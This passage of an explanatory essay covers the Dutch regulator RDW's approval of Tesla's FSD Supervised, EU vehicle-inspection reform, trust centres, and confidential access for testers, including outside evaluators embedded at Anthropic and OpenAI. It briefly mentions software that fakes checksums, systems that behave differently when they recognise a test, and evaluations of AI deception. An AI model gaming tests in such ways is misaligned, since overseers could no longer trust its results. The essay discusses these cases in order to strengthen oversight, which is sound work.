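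Five experts on the regulation of automated vehicles read the exchanges for Reuters and had doubts about RDW's impartiality, partly because its staff wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), which carries the investigation, also quotes RDW's reply that such contact is routine and "does not compromise the independence or thoroughness of our assessment". None of the reported emails suggests that RDW passed a test that the car had failed. However, RDW blacked out large parts of the correspondence, and Tesla clearly had a say in how much testing there would be.

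Tesla's customers also put pressure on RDW and other European regulators. At a shareholder meeting in November 2025, Elon Musk encouraged owners to press for approval. Norwegian, Dutch and other officials then received so many emails that a Norwegian regulator complained about the effort of answering "misled consumers". Tesla's policy manager apologised to him and admitted that such emails usually don't help.

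Article 39 also makes it harder for RDW to be impartial. After approving the system, RDW had to apply for EU-wide approval and present the case to the other countries. If it found a serious weakness now, it would have to argue against its own application.

### Did RDW have enough data?

In June, after a discussion in the Dutch parliament, RDW published an explanation of its work. It had tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather, and done more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment. It had also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe and checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate. Its data experts had reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

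IIHS and Dongchedi could not do anything comparable with the cars they tested. But RDW does not mention the model's weights, training data or source code. It seems to have relied mainly on black-box tests and records of driving, although the law also entitles it to software and algorithms.

Most of the 1.8 million kilometres probably came from Tesla's test cars, because a car averaging 60 km/h covers only 180,000 kilometres in 3,000 hours, a tenth of the total. If RDW divided the 1,000 test runs evenly among 50 scenarios, it ran each one 20 times, and 20 passes in a row rule out only failure rates above 14%. RDW has not said how many scenarios it used or how many runs the car passed.

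To judge the system's safety, RDW compared data from test vehicles that had FSD Supervised with data from recent Teslas that didn't. RDW hasn't explained what it measured. Collision counts would have been of little use, because even a system no safer than manual driving would be expected to have only about one collision in 1.8 million kilometres.

In the European research that it shared with regulators in April 2026, Tesla counted horn honking, rare use of indicators, sharp acceleration and braking, automatic emergency braking and hard cornering instead of crashes. Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the method for Reuters accepted that hard braking can be a useful substitute for crashes, though its relation to crash rates isn't well established. They thought honking and indicator use were poor substitutes. A system designed to indicate before every turn would beat human drivers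 on that measure without necessarily preventing any crashes.

Tesla's study also compared cars driven by its professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The engineers know the system well and are probably quicker to correct it, so part of any difference may come from the drivers. All seven researchers said the study provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. RDW's comparison of test vehicles with other Teslas appears to have the same basic design, so the same objection applies unless RDW corrected for differences between drivers. RDW did not comment on Tesla's European data.

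Tesla also presented RDW with the American crash statistics behind its "ten times safer" claim. RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", but Electrek points out that RDW did not say whether it had checked them. RDW has another good reason to set them aside because, as it stressed in its April statement, the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. By the same reasoning, RDW can't assume that a fault in the American version also exists in the European one, but it should find out whether it does.

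RDW weakened its safety claim within about two months. In April it said that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June it said "at least as safe". The later wording is closer to what Article 39 requires. Neither claim follows from comparing Teslas with other Teslas. RDW would have to compare Tesla's driver monitoring with that of BMW or Ford, for example. It may well have done so, since it also assesses other makers' systems, but it has not published such a comparison.

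RDW also said that correct use of driver assistance makes "a positive contribution to road safety", a stronger claim than Article 39 requires. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* replied that, for this claim to hold, the system must bring benefits beyond those of the emergency braking and other crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires, and must not introduce new risks. ETSC cites research by American insurers that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. That research dates from 2024 and did not cover the European version of Tesla's system, so it is a reason to ask for evidence but does not prove that the benefit doesn't exist.

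RDW's tests were probably enough to show that the system can handle a wide range of traffic while an alert professional supervises it. They could hardly show whether ordinary owners stay alert after using it every day for months. Only customers could provide that evidence, and those in the EU got the system after it was approved. Despite their problems, Tesla's later collision figures from European customers are far more informative than anything RDW could have had in April.

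### "Without any relevant incidents"

RDW's June explanation also gave the figure of 24 million kilometres driven in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents" by nearly 40,000 Teslas "equipped with" FSD Supervised. That distance is too short to support many conclusions about deaths, and the wording causes two further problems.

A car can be equipped with the system while its owner drives manually, so RDW's sentence doesn't establish that the system was on, but it probably was. RDW's figures come to about 600 kilometres per car in the ten weeks since the approval, whereas an average Dutch car covers roughly 2,200 kilometres in that time. Some owners may have received the software late, which would also lower the average. But RDW's total is close to the 23.6 million kilometres of Dutch driving with the system that Tesla counted up to early June, and such a close match would be unlikely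 if the two totals measured different things.

RDW did not define a "relevant incident" either. Tesla's count for almost the same distance includes three collisions, so RDW either considered them irrelevant or did not know about them. RDW may have left out collisions that another driver caused, such as a van hitting a Tesla from behind at a red light. That would be reasonable, but someone has to decide who was at fault, and Tesla has most of the recordings. With a Level 2 system the driver is always responsible, so an assessor could attribute almost any crash to the driver and count no incidents. A near miss in which the driver grabbed the wheel in time would probably not count under any of these definitions.

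The count also depends on what the manufacturer reports and when. In the United States, NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain delays in reporting certain crashes. RDW has increased compulsory reporting from yearly to monthly "for the time being" and says it may investigate further or impose measures on the manufacturer. Monthly reports should reveal a sudden deterioration much sooner, for instance after a faulty update. Outsiders would learn more if RDW published the number of collisions, the distance driven with the system on and its reasons for calling a collision irrelevant.

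### Can others check RDW's conclusion?

Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, found from emails Reuters obtained through a public-records request that Tesla had been pressing RDW since late 2024 to keep documentation about the safety review secret. In April, RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." RDW said in June that it was being as transparent as type-approval law permits, and later told Kirkham and Mannes that releasing details of how it evaluated the system would violate Tesla's commercial secrets.

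Experts on European vehicle-safety law told Kirkham and Mannes that RDW was withholding far too much on this ground. Their objection seems strongest for RDW's own work, because someone who knew how many times a car stopped for a dummy in an RDW test would learn little about how Tesla trained its model.

On 16 April, ETSC asked RDW nine questions that show what information outsiders lacked. RDW's June explanation covers some of the same topics, though it was not a reply to ETSC.

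| What ETSC asked | What RDW said in June |
|---|---|
| What evidence shows a benefit beyond compulsory safety technology? | Described its tests and a comparison with other Teslas, without results |
| How does the car monitor the driver, and does it notice a phone in the driver's hand? | The monitoring is "continuous and strict" |
| How does hands-off driving affect reaction times? | Nothing |
| Did RDW test the system in other EU countries? | Used data from driving "in Europe", without naming countries |
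| Which version of UN Regulation 171 did it apply? | Its tests followed "European regulations" |
| How does it monitor the system in use? | Monthly reports, with further investigation or measures if necessary |
| Did it know about NHTSA's investigations into red lights and impaired cameras? | Nothing |
| May the system drive at night, and did RDW test this? | Tested "a wide range of conditions", without mentioning night |
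| How did it assess drivers' over-reliance after weeks or months? | Nothing specific |

Only the question about monitoring got a reasonably concrete answer. RDW may have had good answers to the others. It would be surprising if it had never tested the system in the dark, and it could have disclosed such tests without revealing a trade secret. The question about over-reliance was harder to answer fully, because that would have required ordinary drivers to use the system for months before the approval.

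Other national authorities saw more than the public did, because they could hear RDW's presentation in the committee, question its staff and drive the cars themselves. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), discussed the approval with Tesla and RDW over the summer and said that it could not yet decide whether to recognise it. But these authorities did not repeat RDW's 18 months of work, and according to Claims Journal, they relied heavily on the Dutch research when deciding how to vote. Another 26 approvals would therefore not make up for any weakness in that research.

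In their emails, officials discussed what they could judge for themselves. A Danish regulator wrote that the cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch one wrote that the system had handled the traffic around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris well. Others were sceptical. Jukka Juhola of Traficom asked whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h, and Nordic officials wondered how the system would react to a moose. Regulators also worried that drivers could get round the features meant to stop them using a phone. The Swedish investigator Hans Nordin was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed the system to exceed the speed limit.

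The objection to speeding had the clearest effect, perhaps because people can notice a car driving too fast without Tesla's data. Tesla had let the system exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. A car needs more than twice the braking distance at 45 km/h as at 30 km/h. After pressure from France, Germany and other countries, Tesla cut the margin to 10%, and it now resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car. Above 130 km/h, drivers must hold the wheel. Tesla also tightened the driver monitoring and gave the system its new name.

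RDW had approved the system before these changes, so other regulators' scrutiny improved it even though they had far less evidence than RDW. But the new margin works only if the system identifies the speed limit correctly, and a Belgian road-safety group found in September that it often doesn't. If the system reads a 30 km/h limit as 50 km/h, a 10% margin allows the car to drive at 55 km/h.

The committee will therefore vote on a different system from the one RDW approved in April. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and Jakobi, citing a Commission letter, reports that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. Lower speeds and earlier warnings should reduce the risk, but the old test results don't automatically apply to the new software. RDW's published figures date from June, so outsiders can't learn from them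 how many of the 1,000 test runs it has repeated since.

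## How can driver assistance be inspected after the car is sold?

An approval such as RDW's covers a car model and the software the authority examined. It can't show what condition a particular car will be in four years later, after a new windscreen, a repaired bumper and dozens of software updates.

### What can change after approval

Driver assistance needs sensors that point in exactly the right direction. If a garage replaces a windscreen and leaves the camera behind it pointing one degree too far to the left, the error for an object 100 metres ahead is about 1.7 metres (100 × tan 1°), roughly half the width of a motorway lane. The car might brake for a lorry in the next lane, or fail to brake for one in its own. Many cars correct small errors and switch the assistance off if the error becomes too large, so the most dangerous error is one that the car doesn't detect. A repair can also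 do harm without moving a sensor. Radar often sits behind the plastic bumper, where thick filler or paint can weaken its signal.

Software can go wrong in a single car, for instance if an update fails to install properly or the owner tampers with the system. An update can also install correctly and still make every car of that model drive worse. An inspector who examines one car at a time would probably miss this, because each car matches the manufacturer's specification.

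The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains that EU law deals with faulty models and badly maintained cars separately. Market surveillance concerns the manufacturer's responsibilities. Authorities test a limited number of vehicles per model, currently only for five years and 100,000 kilometres. Periodic inspection covers almost every registered vehicle throughout its life and checks whether owners maintain minimum standards. It is therefore a good way to find misaligned cameras and bad repairs, but a poor way to deal with a faulty update, because the owner's car would fail for something the manufacturer did.

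### An inspection step by step

An inspector who has half an hour for a five-year-old car can't test its emergency braking by driving it at a dummy at 80 km/h, so she has to combine several indirect checks.

| Step | What the inspector does | What she needs from the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the equipment | Finds out which assistance systems the car should have | A list of the options fitted to that car at the factory |
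| Check the warning lamps | Switches on the ignition and watches whether the right symbols light up and go out | Pictures of the symbols and their meanings |
| Read the fault codes | Connects a reader to the diagnostic socket | Instructions for the car's electronic interface and the meaning of each code |
| Check the software | Reads the version number and a checksum | The approved versions for that car and the correct checksum of each |
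| Trigger the function | Puts a target in front of the radar, or tells the brakes to build up pressure while the car stands on rollers | The commands, and the conditions in which they are safe |
| Compare the result | Checks the distance the radar reports, or the braking force | Reference values and the permitted deviation |

To check lane keeping, an inspector could read the alignment angle stored in the camera, command a small steering movement and measure whether the wheels turn as far as they should.

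An inspector needs the list of factory options to distinguish a car whose owner removed a broken radar from one that never had a radar.

Fault codes are quick to read but show only the faults the car has detected. A workshop can also erase them just before the inspection, and some return only after the car has been driven for a while.

A checksum is a short number calculated from all of the software. Changing even one of the model's weights changes a good checksum, so the inspector can detect the change without seeing the weights or the source code. But the car usually calculates the checksum itself, and manipulated software could report the expected number. Volkswagen's cars similarly produced the readings inspectors wanted. Protected hardware that calculates the checksum separately would make it much harder to fake.

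Triggering the function gives the best evidence, because it shows that the radar takes measurements and the brakes respond. But it tests the parts separately and under easy conditions. The car that failed to brake at dusk for the man with the cardboard box would pass every step, because its sensors, brakes and software all worked as the manufacturer had specified.

### What the EU agreed in December 2026

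The main EU rules on periodic inspection date from 2014 and require a private car to be inspected after four years at the latest, then every two years. In April 2025 the Commission proposed a reform, the roadworthiness package, with 62 new checks of electronic safety systems.

Many governments thought this was too much. Their compromise merged some of the 62 checks into existing ones, made others voluntary and deleted the rest, according to the Council of the EU's *Preparation of the Council meeting (Transport, Telecommunications and Energy)* (2025). Some governments worried about more complicated inspections and the cost of training inspectors, and pointed out that only a limited number of the functions are compulsory in new cars. Others thought the checks would not be too burdensome if test centres could get the manufacturers' data and interpret it with calibrated equipment.

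Parliament wanted to let authorities accept a visual or document check where appropriate, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which sets the three institutions' texts side by side. A visual check would find a cracked windscreen in front of the camera, but not a camera misaligned by one degree.

Negotiators reached a provisional EU deal on vehicle inspections on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026) reports that inspections will cover driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. National authorities will also be able to require an extra safety assessment after a major accident, which could be useful for driver assistance because crash repairs can misalign sensors. Parliament and the Council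 still have to adopt the deal formally.

| | Commission, April 2025 | Council, December 2025 | Parliament, May 2026 | Provisional deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of driver assistance | Part of 62 new checks of electronic safety systems | Some merged, some voluntary, some deleted | Included, but a visual or document check may be enough | Included |
| Technical data for test centres | Free, through national authorities | Free, through authorities or central data bodies | Free, through authorities, with standardised requirements | Not reported |
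| Cars over ten years old | Every year | Every two years | Every two years | Every two years; countries may require more |
| Cars with an unrepaired safety recall | Not covered | Each country may decide to fail them | Fail if the defect is major or dangerous | Not reported |

The recall rule could matter for driver assistance if a manufacturer fixes a dangerous fault with an update that some owners never install. A car without the update would fail its next inspection under Parliament's version of the rule, but under the Council's version it might fail in one country and pass in another.

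### What inspectors may see

In the negotiating texts, all three institutions wanted manufacturers to give national authorities a minimum set of technical information, free of charge and without undue delay. The authorities would then make sure that test centres get it. These texts are the best guide to what the law will say about inspectors' access to manufacturers' data, because neither The Brussels Times nor Europa Press' *La UE acuerda adaptar revisiones técnicas al coche eléctrico* (2026) mentions it.

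Under the Council's text, the information must identify the individual car and its factory-fitted options. It may also include instructions for the electronic interface, fault codes, descriptions of warning lamps, and a way to check that the software is intact and the correct version. This covers most of what our inspector needed. The examples do not include reference values for triggered functions, but the Commission could add them when it writes the detailed rules. Without them, an inspector could trigger the emergency brakes but would not know how much force to expect.

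These rules cover information about how to test a car. They don't entitle anyone to camera images or records of earlier trips, so they would not help someone who wants to know why a car crashed.

Another part of the package may help researchers. Europa Press reports that manufacturers must regularly submit data from connected cars to combat mileage fraud. In the Council's version, they would send odometer readings every three months, which would also go to the EU's statistical office. If this becomes law, outsiders may learn how far each make of car travels, but not how much of that distance they drive with driver assistance on.

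### Timing, and ETSC's criticism

The Commission wanted the new tests to be ready before most cars with these systems are due for their first inspection, but that now looks unlikely. Automatic emergency braking has been compulsory in all new EU cars since July 2024, so the first of these cars are due for inspection by July 2028. Countries will have three years to put the new rules into national law, and test centres will have up to five years to adapt their equipment. If the rules take effect in early 2027, those periods end in 2030 and 2032. A car from 2024 could therefore pass two inspections before anyone has to check its emergency braking.

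ETSC complains in *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026) that the agreement does "the bare minimum for road safety". ETSC had called the governments' position "a systematic dismantling of proposed safety improvements" in *EU Member States cut back on vital vehicle checks* (2025).

If a camera slips out of alignment at a random moment and the car doesn't detect it, the fault lasts on average for half the time between inspections. Switching from inspections every two years to annual ones would therefore cut the average from a year to six months. But more frequent inspections don't help if the inspector can't measure the alignment, so for driver assistance the quality of the test probably matters more than the interval.

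### How many faults would inspectors find?

There is little measured evidence on how to inspect driver assistance after a car is sold. Lawmakers were also unsure, since Parliament wanted the Commission to review the costs and benefits of inspecting electronic safety systems and to reconsider whether each check is necessary.

The Commission concedes in its proposal that vehicle defects cause only a small percentage of road crashes in the EU, and several governments made a similar point in opposing the reform. This suggests that the benefit will be modest. However, crash statistics may underestimate faults in driver assistance. If a car hits a stationary lorry, the police will probably record an inattentive driver and may have no reason to check the camera's angle.

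A good trial would send the same cars through the short inspection and then through a full measurement in a specialist workshop. Routine inspection figures can't replace such a trial, because nobody re-examines the cars that passed. The trial would also have to be large. If 1% of cars had a misaligned camera, a sample of 2,000 cars would include only about 20 with the fault. A sample of 10,000 would include about 100, and researchers could then measure the share that inspectors catch to within about eight percentage points.

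Whoever evaluates an inspection would also need to count false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 cars have misaligned cameras, and the inspection catches 80% of them but also fails 2% of the cars whose cameras are fine. Inspectors would find 80 faults and wrongly fail 198 cars, so over 70% of the owners whose cars failed would pay for a repair they didn't need. If the false-alarm rate were 0.2%, about 20 owners would. A test that rarely fails a good car could therefore be worth introducing even if it misses some faults.

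### The trust centre

The inspection described above depends on a cable and on information that the manufacturer supplies. Some inspection companies and accident investigators want much more information, and they don't want the manufacturer to decide what they see.

While the EU's Data Act was still a proposal, ROADPOL, a network of European traffic police forces, asked for a separate law on vehicle data for official tasks such as inspection, accident investigation and prosecution. It made the request in *Call For Access To Vehicles-of-the-future Data*, a joint appeal with EVU, an association of accident analysts, and the inspection company DEKRA. DEKRA was carrying out about 27 million vehicle inspections a year, so it also had a commercial interest.

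DEKRA's chief executive, Stefan Kölbl, argued that software updates can change the functions an inspector has to check, and that "access to unmodified and non-pre-filtered data is vital". The police wanted the car's records because there may be no driver to question about a crash if the car was driving itself beforehand. EVU's president, Jörg Ahlgrimm, wanted neutral trust centres to store the data, without restrictions by manufacturers.

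CITA, the international association of inspection organisations, had already proposed such a centre in its 2020 position paper, *Trusted and independent TrustCenter ensures safe automated and connected driving*. The centre would be independent of the manufacturers and act on behalf of the government. It would verify the identity of everyone who exchanges data and release only what a "usage profile" allows them to see.

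The paper gives few technical details, but a request might work like this. An inspector's computer requests the fault codes and software version of the car in front of her. The centre checks that she is authorised. It looks up the profile for periodic inspections, which lists the data inspectors may receive, then obtains those data from the car over the mobile network and sends them to her. An accident investigator's profile might also include when the driver took over from the system.

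CITA also wants authorised third parties to check software continuously, because updates are becoming more frequent. A centre could help by checking each night that every car's software version is on a list of approved versions. If 3,000 cars were running unapproved software, the centre would notice within a day, whereas an inspector might not see one of them for two years.

If the centre only receives copies of the data from the manufacturer's server, it can't tell whether they are complete. Cars could instead send the data directly to the centre. CITA's demand for "original" data suggests the direct route, but CITA also expects the centre to use "the available digital infrastructure", which could include manufacturers' servers.

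In the Benavides case, a neutral record of the car's uploads would have shown straight away that Tesla had received the crash data it said it could not find. But even a trust centre with a direct connection to the car would receive only what the manufacturer had programmed the car to record and send, so it would also need rules on what cars must store.

The "central data bodies" in the Council's text would only organise the flow of technical information, such as the meaning of fault codes, from manufacturers to test centres. They would not collect data from cars on the road. Germany already has a similar body called FSD, a company owned by the inspection organisations. It prepares manufacturers' data for inspectors, who read data from the car through an adapter in its diagnostic socket.

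### The carmakers' case

Carmakers' main objection to direct access is cybersecurity. The computers in a car share a network, and in many cars a device on that network can send commands as well as read data. An attacker who got in through an interface meant for inspectors might be able to operate the brakes. The danger is real, as two researchers showed in 2015 when they took control of a Jeep remotely through its mobile connection. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. But the manufacturer had installed that connection itself, so denying inspectors access is not enough to make a car secure.

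The strength of the objection depends on what the inspector is doing. Most steps in the table only require reading data, such as the software version, which a car can report without accepting any commands. Triggering the brakes does require a command, but the inspector can send it through a cable while the car is standing on rollers. An attacker who misused that cable would reach one car at a time. Remote commands to moving cars would be far more dangerous, but periodic inspections don't need them.

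A trust centre would create a new risk, because someone who broke into it might reach cars of every make. Limiting the centre to reading data would reduce the possible damage, though an intruder could still steal a lot of information. Carmakers therefore have a good argument for strict security requirements. Their argument for keeping control of the gateway themselves is weaker, as the Fiat Chrysler ruling on repair information suggests.

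Carmakers also argue that existing law is sufficient. The 2018 type-approval regulation already requires them to provide diagnostic information. But according to the Commission's proposal, feedback from governments and "industry representatives" showed that the rules meant to supply test centres with technical data have been ineffective. The proposal does not name the industry, so these representatives may have come from the test centres themselves, but the Council and Parliament both kept the finding in their own versions.

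Carmakers can also point to owners' right to share data under the Data Act, but this right is of limited use for inspections because it covers only data that a car generates. An inspector also needs the list of approved software versions and the reference values for the brakes, which the car does not generate.

To address the carmakers' concerns about bureaucracy, Parliament wanted the new rules to avoid overlapping with other laws on data access and to burden manufacturers as little as possible. If test centres did not use the data they received, or asked for more, the Commission would propose changes. That seems fair, because it would give inspectors a reason to show which data help them find faults.

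## Can testers be given access without exposing trade secrets or private data?

Carmakers object on cybersecurity grounds to giving testers access to the car itself. They and other manufacturers also object to handing over data, and their reasons are better for some data than for others. For example, a competitor could do a lot with a carmaker's training pictures but very little with its crash count.

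### Four objections

Manufacturers fear that competitors could copy their systems. A carmaker may spend years collecting and labelling pictures of rare situations, and a rival that obtained them would save much of that work. Goyal and colleagues point out that even with ordinary query access, people can work out a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data or train a copy on its outputs.

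How much information a tester could leak depends heavily on the kind of access she has. Suppose she shows a driving model 1,000 pictures and learns only whether it would brake for each. Those 1,000 yes-or-no answers fit into 125 bytes, while a model with a billion two-byte weights takes up two gigabytes. If she also receives a million activations per picture, she has two gigabytes of data too. She couldn't simply convert the activations into the weights, but a company has much more reason to worry about the activations than about the yes-or-no answers.

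Someone could also steal the weights. They hold the result of all the training in a file that may fit on a memory stick, and nobody can take back a stolen copy. Each extra organisation that stores them is another target. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft gives AI laboratories, which usually keep their best models on their own servers, a stronger reason not to share weights with testers than it gives carmakers, which put the weights of their driving models into every car they sell. A determined competitor can already buy a car and try to extract the weights from its computer, although manufacturers try to prevent this.

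Recordings can identify drivers and bystanders. A log of someone's trips usually starts and ends at her home, so deleting her name does little to protect her. Even redacted American crash reports contained enough detail for Lambert to match some to deaths in the local news. Blurring faces helps, but a detector may then miss a pedestrian it would have recognised in the original picture. Bystanders are in a weaker position than drivers because nobody asked them before the car filmed them.

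Finally, manufacturers who know the tests in advance can train their systems to pass them, so testers also have to keep their tests confidential.

| Data | Objections that apply |
|---|---|
| Weights | Copying and theft; some models also memorise private training examples |
| Source code and training methods | Copying |
| Training pictures and other camera recordings | Copying and privacy |
| Trip logs and crash narratives | Mainly privacy |
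| Collisions, distances driven, passes and failures in tests | Hardly any, if the groups are large |
| The tester's unpublished scenarios | Training for the test |

Outsiders such as ETSC have mostly asked for the data in the second-to-last row. A rival can't use a carmaker's bad test result to build a better car, though the carmaker may have commercial reasons to withhold it.

### Confidential access and a public summary

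In *High-risk AI transparency?*, Söderlund (2025) discusses a compromise called "qualified transparency", inspired by the work of the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. A trusted expert body may inspect everything it needs in the public interest, but must by law keep the details confidential. It can then publish a summary of its conclusions.

According to Söderlund, information counts as a trade secret under EU law only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The protection can last indefinitely, but other laws may require a company to disclose trade secrets to authorities and courts in the public interest. So if vehicle law entitles an approval authority to a carmaker's algorithms, the carmaker can't refuse just because they are secret. A university or consumer organisation normally has no such right and needs the manufacturer's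 agreement.

A summary of test results can be specific without revealing how a system works. For example, a tester could report that she ran 40 scenarios 60 times each and that the car failed three of them at least once, always at dusk. A competitor would learn nothing from this about the training data or the weights. RDW had confidential access to Tesla's data but published no such results, so outsiders got much less than qualified transparency could offer.

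Söderlund argues that the AI Act effectively puts the idea into law, because it gives oversight bodies broad access under a duty of confidentiality. She also recognizes that it will have limited effect while manufacturers assess most high-risk systems themselves. An authority may therefore never examine the files it has the right to see.

### Inspection on the manufacturer's premises

Confidentiality duties make a leak punishable but don't prevent it. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of the audit team should see it, at the company's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The tester can then examine weights or source code on a computer that she can't take home. This protects well against theft and against careless storage by the tester. She will still remember what she has read, so a cooling-off period before she may join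 a competitor is useful.

When a tester works on the manufacturer's computers, the company can see which files she opens and which searches she runs, so it may learn what she suspects before she has finished. It could also leave a file off the computers. A tester should therefore bring evidence from elsewhere, such as police reports of crashes, and check whether those crashes appear in the company's records.

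Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled conditions, which weakens any claim that outside access is impossible in principle. But companies usually choose these outsiders themselves, and the outsiders seldom publish what they find.

### Pooled data: PARTS

Several manufacturers can also give their data to a neutral organisation that publishes only combined results. American carmakers do this through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which includes the regulator NHTSA. The carmakers send data about their vehicles to MITRE, a non-profit, rather than to one another. MITRE combines the data with police crash reports from several states.

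The results that PARTS published in early 2025 cover about 98 million vehicles and more than 21 million crashes. Samples this large mostly overcome the difficulty of measuring rare events. Automatic emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% for model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% for 2021 to 2023. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal crashes with them by only about 9%.

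PARTS does not publish these results by brand. Suppose two carmakers sell equal numbers of similar cars, and the braking system prevents 70% of such crashes in one make and 34% in the other. The published average would be 52%, and buyers of the second make would not know that it had the worse system. Participation is voluntary, so the carmakers might refuse to take part if MITRE published a ranking. MITRE could still report the range between the best and worst brands without naming them, so that the public would at least know whether the differences are large.

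Pooling is therefore a good way to find out whether a technology works, but not to judge one manufacturer's product. PARTS also mainly needs data on which equipment a car has, while a similar study of Level 2 assistance would need data on whether the system was on during each trip.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence, according to METR's account, which backlist reproduces in *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a say in which of the non-public evidence it could publish.

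### Secure computing environments

A tester can also analyse the manufacturer's records without receiving them. She writes a program, a protected computer runs it on the records, and she gets only the results. The manufacturer could operate the computer, but a trust centre would be more independent.

A university's program could run on Tesla's trip records in a secure environment, compare similar trips with and without FSD Supervised, and return a few collision rates without showing the researchers where anyone lives. The comparison could show how much of the lower collision rate with FSD Supervised comes from easier driving conditions.

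Results can still reveal private facts. If a researcher asks how many Teslas crashed in a village, then asks again excluding the only red one, the difference shows whether the red car crashed. Operators can refuse to release counts for small groups or add a small random number to every count. These protections most affect small counts, where safety evidence is already limited. Adding a random number between −3 and 3 would change Tesla's 830 major collisions in North America by less than half a per cent, but could change its 12 European collisions by a quarter.

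Some processors can protect both sides by keeping a program and its data encrypted in memory and issuing a signed statement of which program they ran. The manufacturer loads its model's weights and the tester loads her secret test pictures. She receives the model's answers, but neither side can read the other's material. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections, especially when an attacker can physically handle the machine, so this hardware works best in a building that neither side controls. It also can't show that the manufacturer loaded the same weights that it puts into customers' cars.

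### Proving which model took the test

Cryptography can show that a particular model produced an answer, even if the tester never sees the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The manufacturer publishes a checksum of the model's weights, of a kind that nobody can practically reproduce with different weights.
2. The tester sends her pictures.
3. The manufacturer runs the model and computes a "zero-knowledge proof", a piece of data showing that the answers came from the weights with that checksum, without revealing the weights.
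4. The tester's computer verifies the proof.

This would stop the manipulation in Goyal and colleagues' simulations, in which a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The tester could also compare the checksum with the one an inspector reads from a customer's car.

Computing such a proof takes far more work than running the model, which is a problem for large models and long video recordings. A proof also can't show that the test was good, or that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test. Volkswagen could have truthfully proved which software produced its laboratory readings, even though that software made the cars behave differently on the road. The manufacturer also sees the pictures in step 2, so the tester needs new ones for the next test.

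A checksum can also protect the tester's scenarios before the test. She could publish a checksum of her secret list in January, run the tests in March and then release the list. Anyone could check that she hadn't changed it to suit the results, and the manufacturer couldn't have trained its system for it. If the list is short, she has to add a long random number before calculating the checksum. Otherwise the manufacturer could try likely lists until one matched.

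### Evaluators inside the AI laboratories

In 2026 two leading AI companies let outside testers work in their offices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its arrangement on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". It says the company does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations.

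METR's six-member team uses Anthropic's equipment, and the company can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions.

METR had already begun a separate assessment at Anthropic in August, on whether AI is speeding up the company's research. Over 11 weeks it reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

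METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This copying objection is more plausible here than it would be for a crash count, because a competitor would want to know about a method that speeds up research.

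OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September also include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable if publishing a weakness would help attackers to use it, but it should have a fixed limit because customers remain exposed in the meantime.

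In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce describes its terms of access in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI has to approve each staff member and decides whether to grant further access. It pays for the computing power but doesn't pay Transluce. The staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions.

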